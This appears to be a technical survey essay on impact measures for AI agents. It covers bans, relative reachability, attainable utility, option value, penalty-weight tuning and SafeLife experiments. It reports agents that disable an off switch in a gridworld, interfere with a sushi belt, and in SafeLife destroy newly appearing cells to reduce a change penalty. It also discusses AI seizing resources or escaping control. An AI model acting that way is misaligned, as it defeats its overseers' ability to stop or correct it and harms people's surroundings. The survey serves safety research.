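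A safer version exempts a particular result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device would choose one if the AI were off. The designers later announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. The AI has to have little impact *given* that announcement. A random choice would have succeeded one time in a thousand, so success isn't very unusual, and the AI only makes it more likely.

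Armstrong and Levinstein also consider how to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds, the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so providing just one has little impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each then has to act as if the other were off while watching it work.

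These examples show that a ban can permit some very consequential acts. But each exemption needs its own analysis, and a surgical robot would need an exemption that allowed the necessary incision without also allowing harmful ones.

### A ban does not rank violations

A ban only divides plans into permitted and forbidden ones, so it doesn't help the agent choose when every plan is forbidden. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but their risks of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. The doctor should clearly give the third drug, but a rule against any risk of death forbids all three, as well as withholding treatment.

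A ban can also stop restraining the agent after the first violation. If the rule is that no vase may break during a run, then once one breaks, nothing the agent does can make the run comply, and the rule no longer gives it a reason to protect the other vases. The unreachability measure has the same flaw.

Defenders can reply by combining strict priority with a count of violations. Smith scores one death as (−1, 0), two deaths as (−2, 0) and a headache as (0, −1), and compares the first numbers before the second. The first number is −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 for the three drugs, and −1 for withholding treatment, so the doctor gives the third drug.

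The version that Shakerinava and colleagues derive from the Safety First axiom can rank the drugs too. But when they extend it to sequences of events, a catastrophe ends the evaluation, and the score is (−1, 0) whatever happens next. This is reasonable for a catastrophe that leaves nothing to protect. For breakable objects, it can produce strange choices, as when an agent has only these two options in a room with a hundred vases:

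| Plan | Chance of breaking at least one vase | Average number broken |
|---|---|---|
| Break one vase for certain | 100% | 1 |
| Take a 90% risk of breaking all hundred | 90% | 90 |

An agent that maximises the probability of no violation will risk breaking all the vases for a chance of breaking none, whereas one that minimises the expected number of violations will break one.

Counting violations works when they are all alike. If an agent has to either break some vases or delete a customer archive, someone must decide how many broken vases are as bad as losing the archive. Designers who choose a ban to avoid assigning weights to harms may therefore still need to weigh them against each other, even though the agent never trades them for task reward.

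### Stopping other people's irreversible changes

A ban on irreversible change in the world, unlike a ban on irreversible acts by the agent, would require the agent to prevent every such change it could. People and natural processes constantly cause irreversible changes, so the agent might have to stop a person from eating lunch, for example.

The sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues tests whether a penalty makes an agent interfere with its surroundings. The agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal, and the route takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent removes a customer's sushi from the conveyor belt. Without a penalty, it left the sushi alone most of the time. With a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, measured from the starting state, it took the sushi away, so the penalty caused the interference. The plain unreachability penalty didn't,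 but only because the exact starting state can never recur in this environment, so that penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does. A ban on making the starting state unreachable would therefore rule out every plan.

The experiment tested penalties, and taking the sushi did not reduce the agent's reward. A ban could make interference worse, because the agent would accept any loss to its task to prevent the loss of the sushi. If that loss has an impact of 1 and the penalty weight is 2, a penalized agent would give up at most 2 points to prevent it, while an agent under a ban would give up all 50 points from its task.

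An inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the rule then forbids only irreversible changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the experiment, every penalty with an inaction or stepwise inaction baseline led to near-optimal behavior.

The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo a rescue, as when several agents put the vase back on the belt. A ban limited to irreversible losses may avoid this. One version of relative reachability penalizes only irreversible losses, so the agent gets no penalty for lifting the vase off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent then had no reason to put the vase back.

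But the same measure and baseline failed in another gridworld, where an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables it. The agent disabled the switch, presumably because doing nothing would have let it be switched off, and staying on gave it more options than that and took none away. Agents trained with any of the starting-state penalties left the switch alone. So did agents whose penalties used an inaction baseline and counted gains in reachability or attainable utility as well as losses, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable changes.

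### Broad and narrow bans

Two of these objections apply mainly to broad bans. If designers ban only deleting the sole copy of a file, for example, they don't have to decide which of countless physical changes matter, because they have already named the one they want to prevent. Few tasks require that change, so the ban seldom makes useful work impossible.

Whether a ban encourages interference depends more on its wording than on how narrow it is. If it covers only the agent's own deletions, it gives the agent no reason to stop an employee from deleting a file. A rule that the customer archive must survive is just as narrow, but an agent could comply with it by locking the employee out.

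Even with the narrowest ban on an outcome, designers have to decide how much risk of violating it is acceptable and, because the ban doesn't rank violations, what the agent should do when it can't comply. For example, an agent banned from permanently losing files may not know whether a backup still works, and a failing disk may leave it with no option that is sure to save every file.

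## Weighting the penalty by the value of what is disturbed

An agent that can't save every file on a failing disk needs information about which files matter most. Designers who use a weighted penalty need similar information about everything the agent might disturb, because the agent will still disturb something if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty.

Ideally, the penalty for a disturbance would equal the value it destroys, in units of task reward. The agent would then cause the disturbance only when the task gained more than people lost. Suppose disturbance *i* destroys value *v*ᵢ and the impact measure gives it a score of *m*ᵢ. The penalty is λ*m*ᵢ, so the ideal requires

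λ = *v*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ

for every *i*. Since there is only one λ, the value lost per unit of measured impact has to be the same for everything the agent could disturb.

### A vase and a drawing

Suppose a robot can gain 8 points by taking a route that breaks a vase. In another house, it can gain 8 points by driving over a child's only drawing. The vase is worth 2 points to its owner and the drawing is worth 50, so the robot should break the vase and spare the drawing. But the impact measure gives each loss a score of 1.

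No penalty weight produces that behavior. If λ is below 8, the robot destroys both objects, and if λ is above 8, it spares both. At exactly 8, it is indifferent between destroying and sparing the object in each house.

The designers could choose a compromise weight. Suppose the robot meets vases and drawings equally often, and the gain from destroying one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 points. The weight with the smallest average loss is 26, halfway between 2 and 50. The robot wrongly spares vases when the gain is between 2 and 26, and wrongly destroys drawings when it is between 26 and 50. These mistakes lose an average of 4.8 points per encounter.

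This compromise depends on what the robot will encounter. If there are nine vases for every drawing, the best single weight falls to 6.8, so the robot destroys the drawing for a gain of 8.

Changing the impact scores works better. If the vase scored 0.04 and the drawing 1, then with a weight of 50 the penalty would be 2 points for the vase and 50 for the drawing, which leads to the right choice for any gain.

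*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant with the same problem. An AI earns reward for production and receives a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases. Some possible waste products are toxic, while others, such as oxygen, are harmless.

Suppose, for example, that two reactions each earn 10 points, but one releases 1 kilogram of toxic waste and the other 3 kilograms of oxygen. The AI chooses the toxic reaction if the penalty weight is below 10 and shuts down the plant if it is above 10. It never chooses the harmless reaction, because that reaction earns the same reward and incurs a larger penalty.

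Lindner and colleagues divide what designers want into a reward for the task and a reward for how the agent treats its surroundings. Penalizing change is a rough substitute for the second reward, and it assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. It can also discourage improvements. If the plant's AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on all change would discourage the AI from using it.

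### Counting lost states

The unreachability measure gives every irreversible change the maximum score, so it can't distinguish the vase from the drawing. Relative reachability, the alternative that Krakovna and colleagues propose, measures how many possible states the agent can no longer reach. For a current state *s* and a baseline state *s′*, it is

d(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(R(*s′*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0).

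Here R is reachability, |*S*| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. The maximum with zero means states the agent has made easier to reach don't reduce the score.

Suppose a room contains one vase and one drawing, each either intact or destroyed, which makes four possible states. Without discounting, all four are reachable at the start. Breaking the vase makes the two states with an intact vase unreachable, so the impact is 2/4 = 0.5. Destroying the drawing also has an impact of 0.5.

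If the robot destroys both, it loses three of the four states and the impact is 0.75. Unlike with unreachability, the second loss adds to the impact, but only half as much as the first. In a room with many such objects, each loss would add half as much as the one before, so the tenth broken vase would add only about 0.001.

The scores also depend on how designers describe the room. Suppose the robot can move the vase among ten places, while the drawing stays pinned to the wall. The vase now has 11 possible conditions, ten intact and one broken, and the drawing has two, so the room has 22 states. Breaking the vase removes 20 of them, for an impact of 0.91. Destroying the drawing removes 11, for an impact of 0.5. Breaking the vase now scores as the greater loss because the vase can be in more places.

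### Counting goals and future tasks

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) proposed attainable utility preservation in his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. It scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as

d(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |Vᵣ(*s′*) − Vᵣ(*s*)|,

where 𝓡 is a set of auxiliary reward functions, |𝓡| is their number, and Vᵣ(*s*) is the highest return the agent could earn from state *s* if *r* were its reward. The agent never receives these auxiliary rewards. They only help to measure what it could still do.

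Suppose there are ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 otherwise. Four require a container that holds water, and none requires the drawing. Breaking the only vase then has an impact of 0.4, and destroying the drawing has an impact of 0.

Because the penalty uses the absolute value, gains in ability count as impact too. If the robot picks up a master key that makes three more goals achievable, the impact is 0.3. Turner wants gains to count because an agent that seizes resources or escapes human control usually becomes better at achieving almost any goal. In his post, he contrasts making one paperclip, which leaves the agent able to do most other things, with turning the whole planet into paperclips.

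The future-tasks approach, a later proposal by Krakovna and other colleagues, rewards the agent for leaving later tasks feasible. Each possible task *i* pays 1 for reaching a certain goal state. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, restate the method, which in a deterministic environment gives the agent a bonus at the end of its current task of

β Σᵢ F(*i*) min(Vᵢ(*s*), Vᵢ(*s′*)).

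F(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, Vᵢ is the best return the agent could earn on it, and β is the weight on the whole bonus. At each step before the end, the agent receives the same bonus multiplied by 1 − γ, which represents the chance that the current task ends at that step and the next one begins. The minimum stops the agent from earning a larger bonus by making a task easier than it would be in the baseline state *s′*.

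This bonus is closely related to relative reachability. For any two numbers, min(*a*, *b*) = *b* − max(*b* − *a*, 0), so the final bonus equals

β Σᵢ F(*i*)Vᵢ(*s′*) − β Σᵢ F(*i*) max(Vᵢ(*s′*) − Vᵢ(*s*), 0).

If the agent can't influence the baseline, the first sum is a constant and doesn't affect its choices. The rest penalizes lost feasibility. With one equally likely task for each state, this penalty becomes the relative reachability penalty. Naiff and Goel also note that the two penalties are equivalent in deterministic environments.

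### Where value enters

Relative reachability and attainable utility are both cases of a general form that Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(*s*; *s′*) = Σₓ *w*ₓ *f*(Vₓ(*s′*) − Vₓ(*s*)).

Each *x* is something the measure counts, such as a state or a goal, and *w*ₓ is its weight. The function *f* determines whether gains count as well as losses. The final penalty in the future-tasks approach also has this form.

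| Measure | What it counts | Weight on each | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | States | Equal | Losses |
| Attainable utility | Auxiliary goals | Equal | Losses and gains |
| Future tasks | Possible later tasks | Chance of each task | Losses |

Equal weights treat every state or goal as equally important, so they are not neutral. Designers who know the true values can set the weights to match. For example, if the goal of having an intact vase has weight 2 and the goal of having an intact drawing has weight 50, losing the vase incurs a penalty of 2 and losing the drawing a penalty of 50, and λ can be set to 1.

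The scale of an auxiliary reward acts as a weight. Naiff and Goel describe a version of attainable utility that divides the total change by the total the agent could attain if it did nothing. Rescaling every auxiliary reward by the same number therefore leaves the impact unchanged, but rescaling only one of them changes it. If an intact vase and an intact drawing are each worth 1, losing either has an impact of 1/2. If the designers raise the drawing's reward to 25, losing the drawing has an impact of 25/26 and losing the vase has an impact of 1/26. With a penalty weight of 52, the penalty is 50 points for losing the drawing and 2 points for losing the vase.

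The future-tasks approach uses the probabilities F(*i*) as weights, so things people rarely need get little weight. An office may use its vase every week and its fire extinguisher once in thirty years. Because every task has the same reward, the vase would count for far more. To protect the extinguisher, designers would have to set the probability of needing it above the real one or give some tasks a reward greater than 1, and either change requires a judgement about what matters.

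Choosing *f* also involves a judgement, because penalizing gains in ability discourages an agent from making helpful changes as well as from seizing power.

### The dispute over value-neutral measures

Researchers disagree about the extent to which an impact measure can leave out human values. If a measure counts displaced mass, as in Armstrong's planetary-orbit example, any λ low enough to let the AI act at all would impose almost no penalty for killing every human.

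*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a more everyday example. A robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people only want a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the water is difficult. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nothing can replace it.

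The physical event is the same in all three cases. Leaving every bucket alone isn't a solution either. Armstrong points out that almost any action could cause great and irreparable harm according to *some* set of goals, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing. He concludes that a measure has to include some human preferences to determine when the robot may, must or must not kick the bucket.

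In a comment on the post, Krakovna says those preferences can enter in two places. The penalty weight λ represents the value of the bucket *relative to the task*. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, designers can lower λ so that the robot kicks the bucket. The weights on states or goals represent the value of the bucket *in itself*. She thinks designers don't need to supply all of these weights, because an agent could infer some preferences from the state it finds the world in. Armstrong agrees that a measure needs some, but not all, of people's preferences.

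Another commenter, michaelcohen, thinks attainable utility might get some of this right without any information about human preferences. Spilling a salt mixture that is expensive to recreate sets back every goal that requires it by roughly the cost of a replacement, while spilling a cheap one does less damage to those goals. He isn't sure the measure works this way, but the argument seems plausible for things with many uses. It doesn't help with the husband's bathwater or the child's drawing, which few goals require.

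Rohin Shah makes a more general objection in a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He thinks it is hard for one measure to have three properties:

- *objectivity*, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values;
- *safety*, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan;
- *non-trivialness*, meaning that the AI can still do some useful things.

A penalty can easily be objective and safe but leave the agent useless. Turner's agent has a utility between 0 and 1, so if every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 1.01, no action is ever worth taking. This penalty is objective, and it is safe where doing nothing is harmless. A penalty of zero for every action would also be objective and would leave the agent free to act, but it would not prevent any catastrophe.

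Shah also imagines a society that cares enormously about humans being the best board game players. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, would be a catastrophe for that society. A measure that ignores values can't both permit AlphaGo in the actual world and forbid it in the imagined one. Shah strongly suspects that his claim is true but doesn't prove it.

Turner replied that attainable utility picks up some human preferences indirectly. If people would switch the agent off for doing something, that action changes what the agent will be able to achieve, so it counts as high-impact. Shah thought this might capture a good part of what people want, but that the amount would depend heavily on the environment. For example, he thought the agent couldn't stop an asteroid that was about to wipe people out, even though it would know they wanted it to. He also argued that the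 more a measure relies on approval, the less neutral it is.

Turner gives a different reply in *Deducing Impact* (2019), arguing that impact depends on what someone values and where they are. A traffic jam matters greatly to a late commuter and hardly at all to anyone else, but the sun exploding would matter to almost any agent on Earth, whatever its goals. Part of impact therefore depends on a particular agent's values, and part is common to almost all agents.

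In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Turner says the important thing is that the agent doesn't take away people's power to get what they want. On this view, a low-impact AI doesn't need a correct score for every bucket, because people can still correct the agent if it spills the wrong one.

This reply seems stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary side effects. Killing or disempowering people would prevent them from achieving almost any goal, so designers may be able to penalize it without knowing much about what those people value. Losing the drawing, however, would matter only to a few people. An agent could destroy it without gaining any power, and a later correction wouldn't bring it back.

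Krakovna mostly agrees with Shah. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the host, Daniel Filan, asked her what distinguishes an agent deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city from other effects on the climate, except that people care about the city. She answered that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful in the way designers want.

### Learning the weights from people

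If the weights have to reflect human values, the agent could learn them from people instead of having designers write them all down. Lindner and colleagues summarize several methods. Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent ask a human overseer which features of the environment it may change, choosing the most informative questions. Shah and colleagues infer what people care about from how they have already arranged the world. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein learn a separate penalty for side effects, which the agent then reduces while staying close to its best performance on the task.

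If a vase in a busy hallway is intact, people must have walked around it many times, which suggests that they wanted to keep it. A drawing on the wall is weaker evidence of what people value, since leaving it there takes no effort. An agent that judged value by the effort people make to preserve something might rank the vase above the drawing.

Asking people directly can correct this, but if the owner says only that the robot may break the vase, the robot still doesn't know whether a gain of 1 point is enough to justify breaking it. Asking whether it may break the vase to gain 8 points is more informative, because the answer shows whether the owner values the vase at more or less than 8 points. With six such questions, each halving the remaining range, the robot could narrow a value between 0 and 64 to within 1 point. Asking this many questions is practical for one vase, but not for every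 object in a house.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high impact score as a signal to ask for feedback, rather than only as a penalty. The robot would then ask about the vase and the drawing when its route put them at risk, and ignore most other objects. The measure would only need to detect both losses, not rank them correctly.

Basing the weights on learned values is risky. Designers add an impact penalty partly because the task reward may be wrong, and weights that come from the same kind of learning may be wrong in the same places. If the agent learns that the drawing is worth 5, it will destroy the drawing for a gain of 8 and treat the trade as a good one. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about hand-written auxiliary goals, which are as open to misspecification as any other reward.

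The information a penalty needs may still be easier to learn than a full account of human values. An agent can know that it shouldn't destroy a family's photographs without knowing what would make the family's life go well. In the bucket discussion, Krakovna says a measure should require less information about preferences than learning human values in general. By that standard, a rough ranking of what people would hate to lose could be useful.

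### Counting other people's prospects

The reachability and attainable utility measures above depend on what the agent can still do, so a robot that has no use for a drawing loses nothing by destroying it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead have the agent consider what others will be able to achieve after it has finished.

Their agent receives its own reward, multiplied by a number α₁, at every step. When it reaches a final state *s*, it also receives

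γα₂F(*s*),

where F now summarizes the prospects of others and γ is the discount factor. They call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it uses a set of possible value functions, each with a probability. Each value function V gives the return that someone could expect from a given state. The paper considers three versions of F:

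- the average of V(*s*) over all the value functions;
- the lowest V(*s*) among those with any chance of being correct;
- the average of min(V(*s*), V(*s*₀)), where *s*₀ is the starting state.

One experiment compares this approach, using the average, with a version of future tasks in which the agent considers only its own later prospects. Agents use a kitchen one after another, and cooking leaves traces of peanut. Cleaning them up takes one step and would be enough for the first agent to cook there again. But the next agent has an allergy and can't cook unless the first one disinfects the kitchen, which takes two steps. The first agent disinfected the kitchen when it considered the next agent's prospects, but only cleaned it when it considered just its own, which left the next agent unable to use it.

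In another case, a tall agent puts the salt back after cooking. When it considered only its own future use, it could leave the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent needed an extra step to reach it. It didn't do this when it considered the shorter agent. These are small gridworlds in which the agent already knows what the next agent needs, so they show what the reward favors when that knowledge is correct, but not how well an agent could acquire it.

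The choice of F determines whose losses the agent may trade for whose gains. In a third experiment, six agents that start in different places take turns playing with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. If F is the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to the majority. If F is the lowest value, it minimizes the distance to the agent farthest away. Under the third version of F, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

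Suppose a robot can destroy the child's drawing in a way that takes 50 points from the child and gives ten neighbors 6 points each. If each of these eleven people is equally likely to use the house next, the average rises by 10/11 of a point, so the first version favors destroying the drawing. The third version counts only the child's loss, so the average falls by 50/11 points.

Even the third version allows some compensation. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn in an earlier version of their paper that an agent might cause harm and then do just enough good to balance it. For example, the robot could break a neighbor's vase and then weed her garden. If a single value function covers both the vase and the garden, her total prospects are no worse than at the start, and the robot receives no penalty for breaking the vase.

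Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with inaccurate beliefs about what others want may harm them. In some cases, an agent may avoid finishing its task because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. Different people's rewards may also be on very different scales, and it is hard to choose coefficients that make them comparable. If the child rates the drawing at 50 and a neighbor rates a parking space at 5,000, we can't conclude from the numbers alone that the parking space matters more.

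### Option value

The loss from an irreversible change can exceed people's current estimate of the value of what it destroys, because the change also removes their chance to decide later, when they know more. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible step, even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

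Suppose clearing a forest yields 40 points now or 36 later. There is a 30% chance that keeping the forest is worth 100 points, perhaps because it protects a town from floods, and a 70% chance that keeping it is worth nothing. People will find out which before the later date.

If they were never going to find out, they would do better to clear the forest now for 40 than to wait. Keeping it would be worth 30 on average, so if they waited, they would still clear it, but for 36.

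Because they will find out, they can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 36 = 55.2,

which is more than the 40 from clearing now. The chance to learn has raised the value of waiting from 36 to 55.2, so the option is worth 19.2.

This is the amount to charge an agent that sees only the income from clearing. Without a penalty, it compares 40 now with 36 later and clears the forest. With a penalty of 19.2 for clearing early, it compares 20.8 with 36 and waits. If clearing now were worth 60, the agent would compare 40.8 with 36 and clear the forest, which is correct because 60 is more than 55.2. The calculation assumes that someone will stop the agent later if the forest proves valuable.

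If an agent's reward includes the forest's possible value and its plans account for what it will learn, it already compares 40 with 55.2. Adding the premium would count the same loss twice, and the agent would wrongly reject an offer of 60 to clear the forest now.

The premium depends on how much people stand to learn. If *p* is the chance that the forest proves valuable, the premium is 64*p* when *p* is at most 0.36 and 36(1 − *p*) when *p* is higher. The premium is zero when *p* is 0 or 1, since there is nothing to find out. Clearing a forest that everyone knows to be worthless therefore carries no premium, even though it can't be undone. A measure that counts lost states would still penalize it.

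When the forest is probably valuable, most of the penalty for clearing it reflects an ordinary expected loss. If *p* is 0.9, waiting is worth 93.6, so the penalty for clearing early should be 57.6. Of that, 3.6 is option value, and the other 54 is the difference between the forest's expected value, 90, and the 36 from clearing it later.

With these payoffs, the premium never exceeds 23.04, however likely the forest is to prove valuable. It would be larger if more were at stake, but it stays finite as long as the forest's possible worth is finite. An absolute ban on clearing early acts like an infinite premium. If someone offered 1,000 points to clear the forest now, an agent under the ban would still wait, giving up an average of 944.8 points to keep an option worth 19.2.

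## Choosing the weight, and what experiments show

Even if a measure scores every loss in proportion to its value, designers still have to choose the penalty weight λ. A capable agent has too many possible plans to list, so designers would probably have to find λ by trial and error.

### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

The obvious method, which Armstrong and Levinstein compare to tuning a dial, is to start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something that improves its task score. The designers start high because a weight that is too high only wastes a trial, while one that is too low may let the AI destroy something irreplaceable.

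Suppose the designer tests the delivery robot with its original four plans, starting at λ = 16 and halving the weight after each trial. The robot stays put at 16 and 8, then takes the detour at 4. The designer can stop there, well above 0.5, the weight below which the robot breaks the vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider the method especially safe. Designers have little idea of the correct weight, so they also have little idea how fast to approach it. They might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then jump over the useful range in the next step. The robot's designer would skip it if she subtracted 8 each time instead of halving. The weight would go from 16 to 8 to 0, and the robot's first action would be to break the vase.

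Their second objection, which they call the central failure, is that there may be no useful range of weights if the mere news that the AI has acted would have a large impact. Changing the weight in smaller steps wouldn't help, because the AI would go from doing nothing to causing major disruption at whatever weight it first acts.

### How wide the safe range has to be

Alex Turner offers an answer to the first objection in his post on mowing lawns and delivering newspapers. He separates reasonable plans, which do the task well enough, from catastrophic ones, and asks how far the weight can fall after the agent first chooses a reasonable plan before it chooses a catastrophic one.

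Assume that utility lies between 0 and 1 and that doing nothing has no impact. Let *I* be the largest impact of any reasonable plan, leaving out dominated ones, and let *C* be the smallest impact of any catastrophe. Let *s* be the difference in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans. Turner calls the plans *α-buffered* if the weight can fall by a factor of at least 1 + α between two points. At the first, the agent is sure to have found a satisfactory plan. The second is the earliest at which a catastrophe could become its best plan. His simplified condition for this is

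*C*/*I* ≥ (1 + α)/*s*.

The condition follows from two comparisons:

1. The best reasonable plan earns more than *s* extra utility over any plan too weak to count as reasonable, for at most *I* extra impact. Once λ has fallen to *s*/*I*, the agent prefers it to all the weak plans.
2. A catastrophe earns at most 1 more than doing nothing and has an impact of at least *C*. The agent therefore rejects every catastrophe while λ is above 1/*C*.

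If the weight is between 1/*C* and *s*/*I*, the agent does something useful and nothing catastrophic. The ratio of *s*/*I* to 1/*C* is *sC*/*I*, and Turner's condition requires this ratio to be at least 1 + α.

In his example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of a reasonable plan, and the utility spread is 0.3. The factor is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α is 2, as he says. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and catastrophes at least 10, the safe range for λ runs from 0.3 down to 0.1. A designer who knew these figures could set λ to 0.2 and get a reasonable plan on the first try.

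A designer who knew only that the top of the range was three times its bottom could still search safely by halving the weight, because halving can't skip a range that wide. Starting from one million, the weight lands at about 0.24 after 22 halvings. Subtracting 1 each time would take a million steps, and the last step, from 1 to 0, would skip the entire range.

Turner also gives a sharper condition, which compares a catastrophe with a reasonable plan rather than with doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophe has at most 0.6 more utility than that plan and at least 9 more units of impact. The agent then rejects catastrophes at any weight above 0.6/9, or about 0.067. The safe range now spans a factor of 0.3/0.067 = 4.5. Turner calls this 4.5-buffering, but 4.5 is the value of 1 + α, so by his definition α is 3.5. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

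### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem uses a few bounds in place of a list of every plan, which saves work, but the bounds must also hold for plans nobody has thought of.

| Catastrophe's impact ÷ reasonable plan's impact | Utility spread | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | none (0.6) |
| 10 | 0.03 | none (0.3) |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3 |

The second row shows a case where the impact measure badly underrates a single catastrophe. If reasonable plans have an impact of 1 and the catastrophe scores 2, the catastrophe could become worthwhile at any weight below 0.5. The designer lowering the weight toward 0.3 might get the catastrophe before a reasonable plan. Turner assumes a sound impact measure here. He admits that designers will have to argue informally for the ratio, but he thinks it is at least the right quantity to argue about. The argument is harder to make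 for a more capable system, because it can search for harmful plans that the measure scores low.

The third row shows that a good measure isn't always enough. Suppose a spam filter's utility is the share of spam it catches, and its designers would accept anything from 95% to 98%. The spread is only 0.03, so even a tenfold gap in impact doesn't guarantee that any weight will work. The designers could widen the spread by accepting a worse filter. If they insist on 95%, catastrophes need to have 100 times the impact of a reasonable plan to give the same threefold range of weights.

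Turner also points out that proving the safe range spans a factor of 2 doesn't establish whether a search can safely start at λ = 1. The factor gives only the ratio between the ends of the range, and their actual values depend on the units used to measure impact. If reasonable plans score 0.0001 and catastrophes 0.001, the safe range in Turner's tenfold example runs from 3,000 down to 1,000, so a search that started at λ = 1 would begin far below it.

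He suggests taking the unit from something harmless, such as the impact of making one paperclip. The designers would first set λ to 1 divided by that impact, then to a half, a third, a quarter of that value, and so on. At the first setting, anything with more impact than a paperclip incurs a penalty greater than the 1 point of utility the agent could gain. No step more than halves λ, so the search can't skip over a safe range that spans a factor of 2. The search could be slow, though. If a reasonable plan has the impact of a million paperclips and the spread is 0.3, the guarantee takes effect only after about 3.3 million steps.

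Armstrong and Levinstein's second objection still applies, in a more precise form. If any visible action disrupts the world about as much as a catastrophe does, *C*/*I* is close to 1 and the condition fails. The buffer also doesn't protect against small irreversible losses. Destroying a child's drawing may add so little impact that a plan that does so still counts as reasonable.

The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best plan at every weight. Agents that learn by trial and error often don't find it, and most of the experimental evidence comes from these agents.

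### Sweeping the weight in SafeLife

The earliest tests of impact penalties used small gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, reported results for unreachability at the best penalty weight they found. Such results can show that a measure works at some weight, or that it fails at every weight tried. For a designer who has to choose the weight in advance, it matters just as much how wide the range of working weights is.

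Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, tested several weights in a larger and less predictable world. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbors are alive, so a small change can spread across the board. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area, or 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the researchers wanted to see whether it would leave them alone.

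Wainwright and Eckersley deliberately used a simple penalty. The agent lost λ points for each cell that differed from its starting condition, apart from the agent's own cell and its targets, and got the points back if it restored the cell. They thought relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds as large and changeable as theirs.

They tested the trained agents on 100 fixed levels of each type, playing each level ten times. To score side effects, they compared the board after the agent's run with a board where it had done nothing, averaging each over 1,000 further steps. The score depends on how far cells would have to move to turn one average board into the other. A score of zero means no damage, and the figures below are fractions of the most damage possible on a level.

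The first table covers boards where nothing moves unless the agent disturbs it.

| Weight λ | Creation task done | Green damage | Removal task done | Green damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.35 | 76% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.33 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | 49% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.13 | 53% | 0.10 |

Raising the weight reduces damage but also reduces the work done, and Wainwright and Eckersley conclude that no single weight is clearly best. They thought a weight of 1 was a good compromise for both tasks, although they described the agents' safety at that weight as still quite poor. At higher weights, the agents came closer to doing nothing. In the creation task at λ = 1.5, the average run lasted 980 of about 1,000 allowed steps, compared with 499 without a penalty.

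In the removal task, the agent trained at λ = 2 did more work and caused less damage than the one trained at 1.5. If both agents had found their best plans, the one with the higher weight couldn't have earned more task reward. Only one agent was trained per setting, so the difference may be due to chance in training. This is a problem for designers who lower the weight step by step, because they can't be sure whether a change in behavior comes from the new weight or the new training run.

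#### When the board changes by itself

Other levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. The yellow patterns grow back if the agent disturbs them, so a careful agent would focus on not disturbing the green ones. The removal task on these boards produced the following results.

| Weight λ | Task done | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
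| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone gives a yellow score of about 0.1, so the unpenalized agent did no measurable harm to the yellow patterns. At λ = 0.5, damage to them was ten times as high. Because the penalty measured change from the starting state, the agent earned points by destroying the new cells. Wainwright and Eckersley note that such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them create new patterns.

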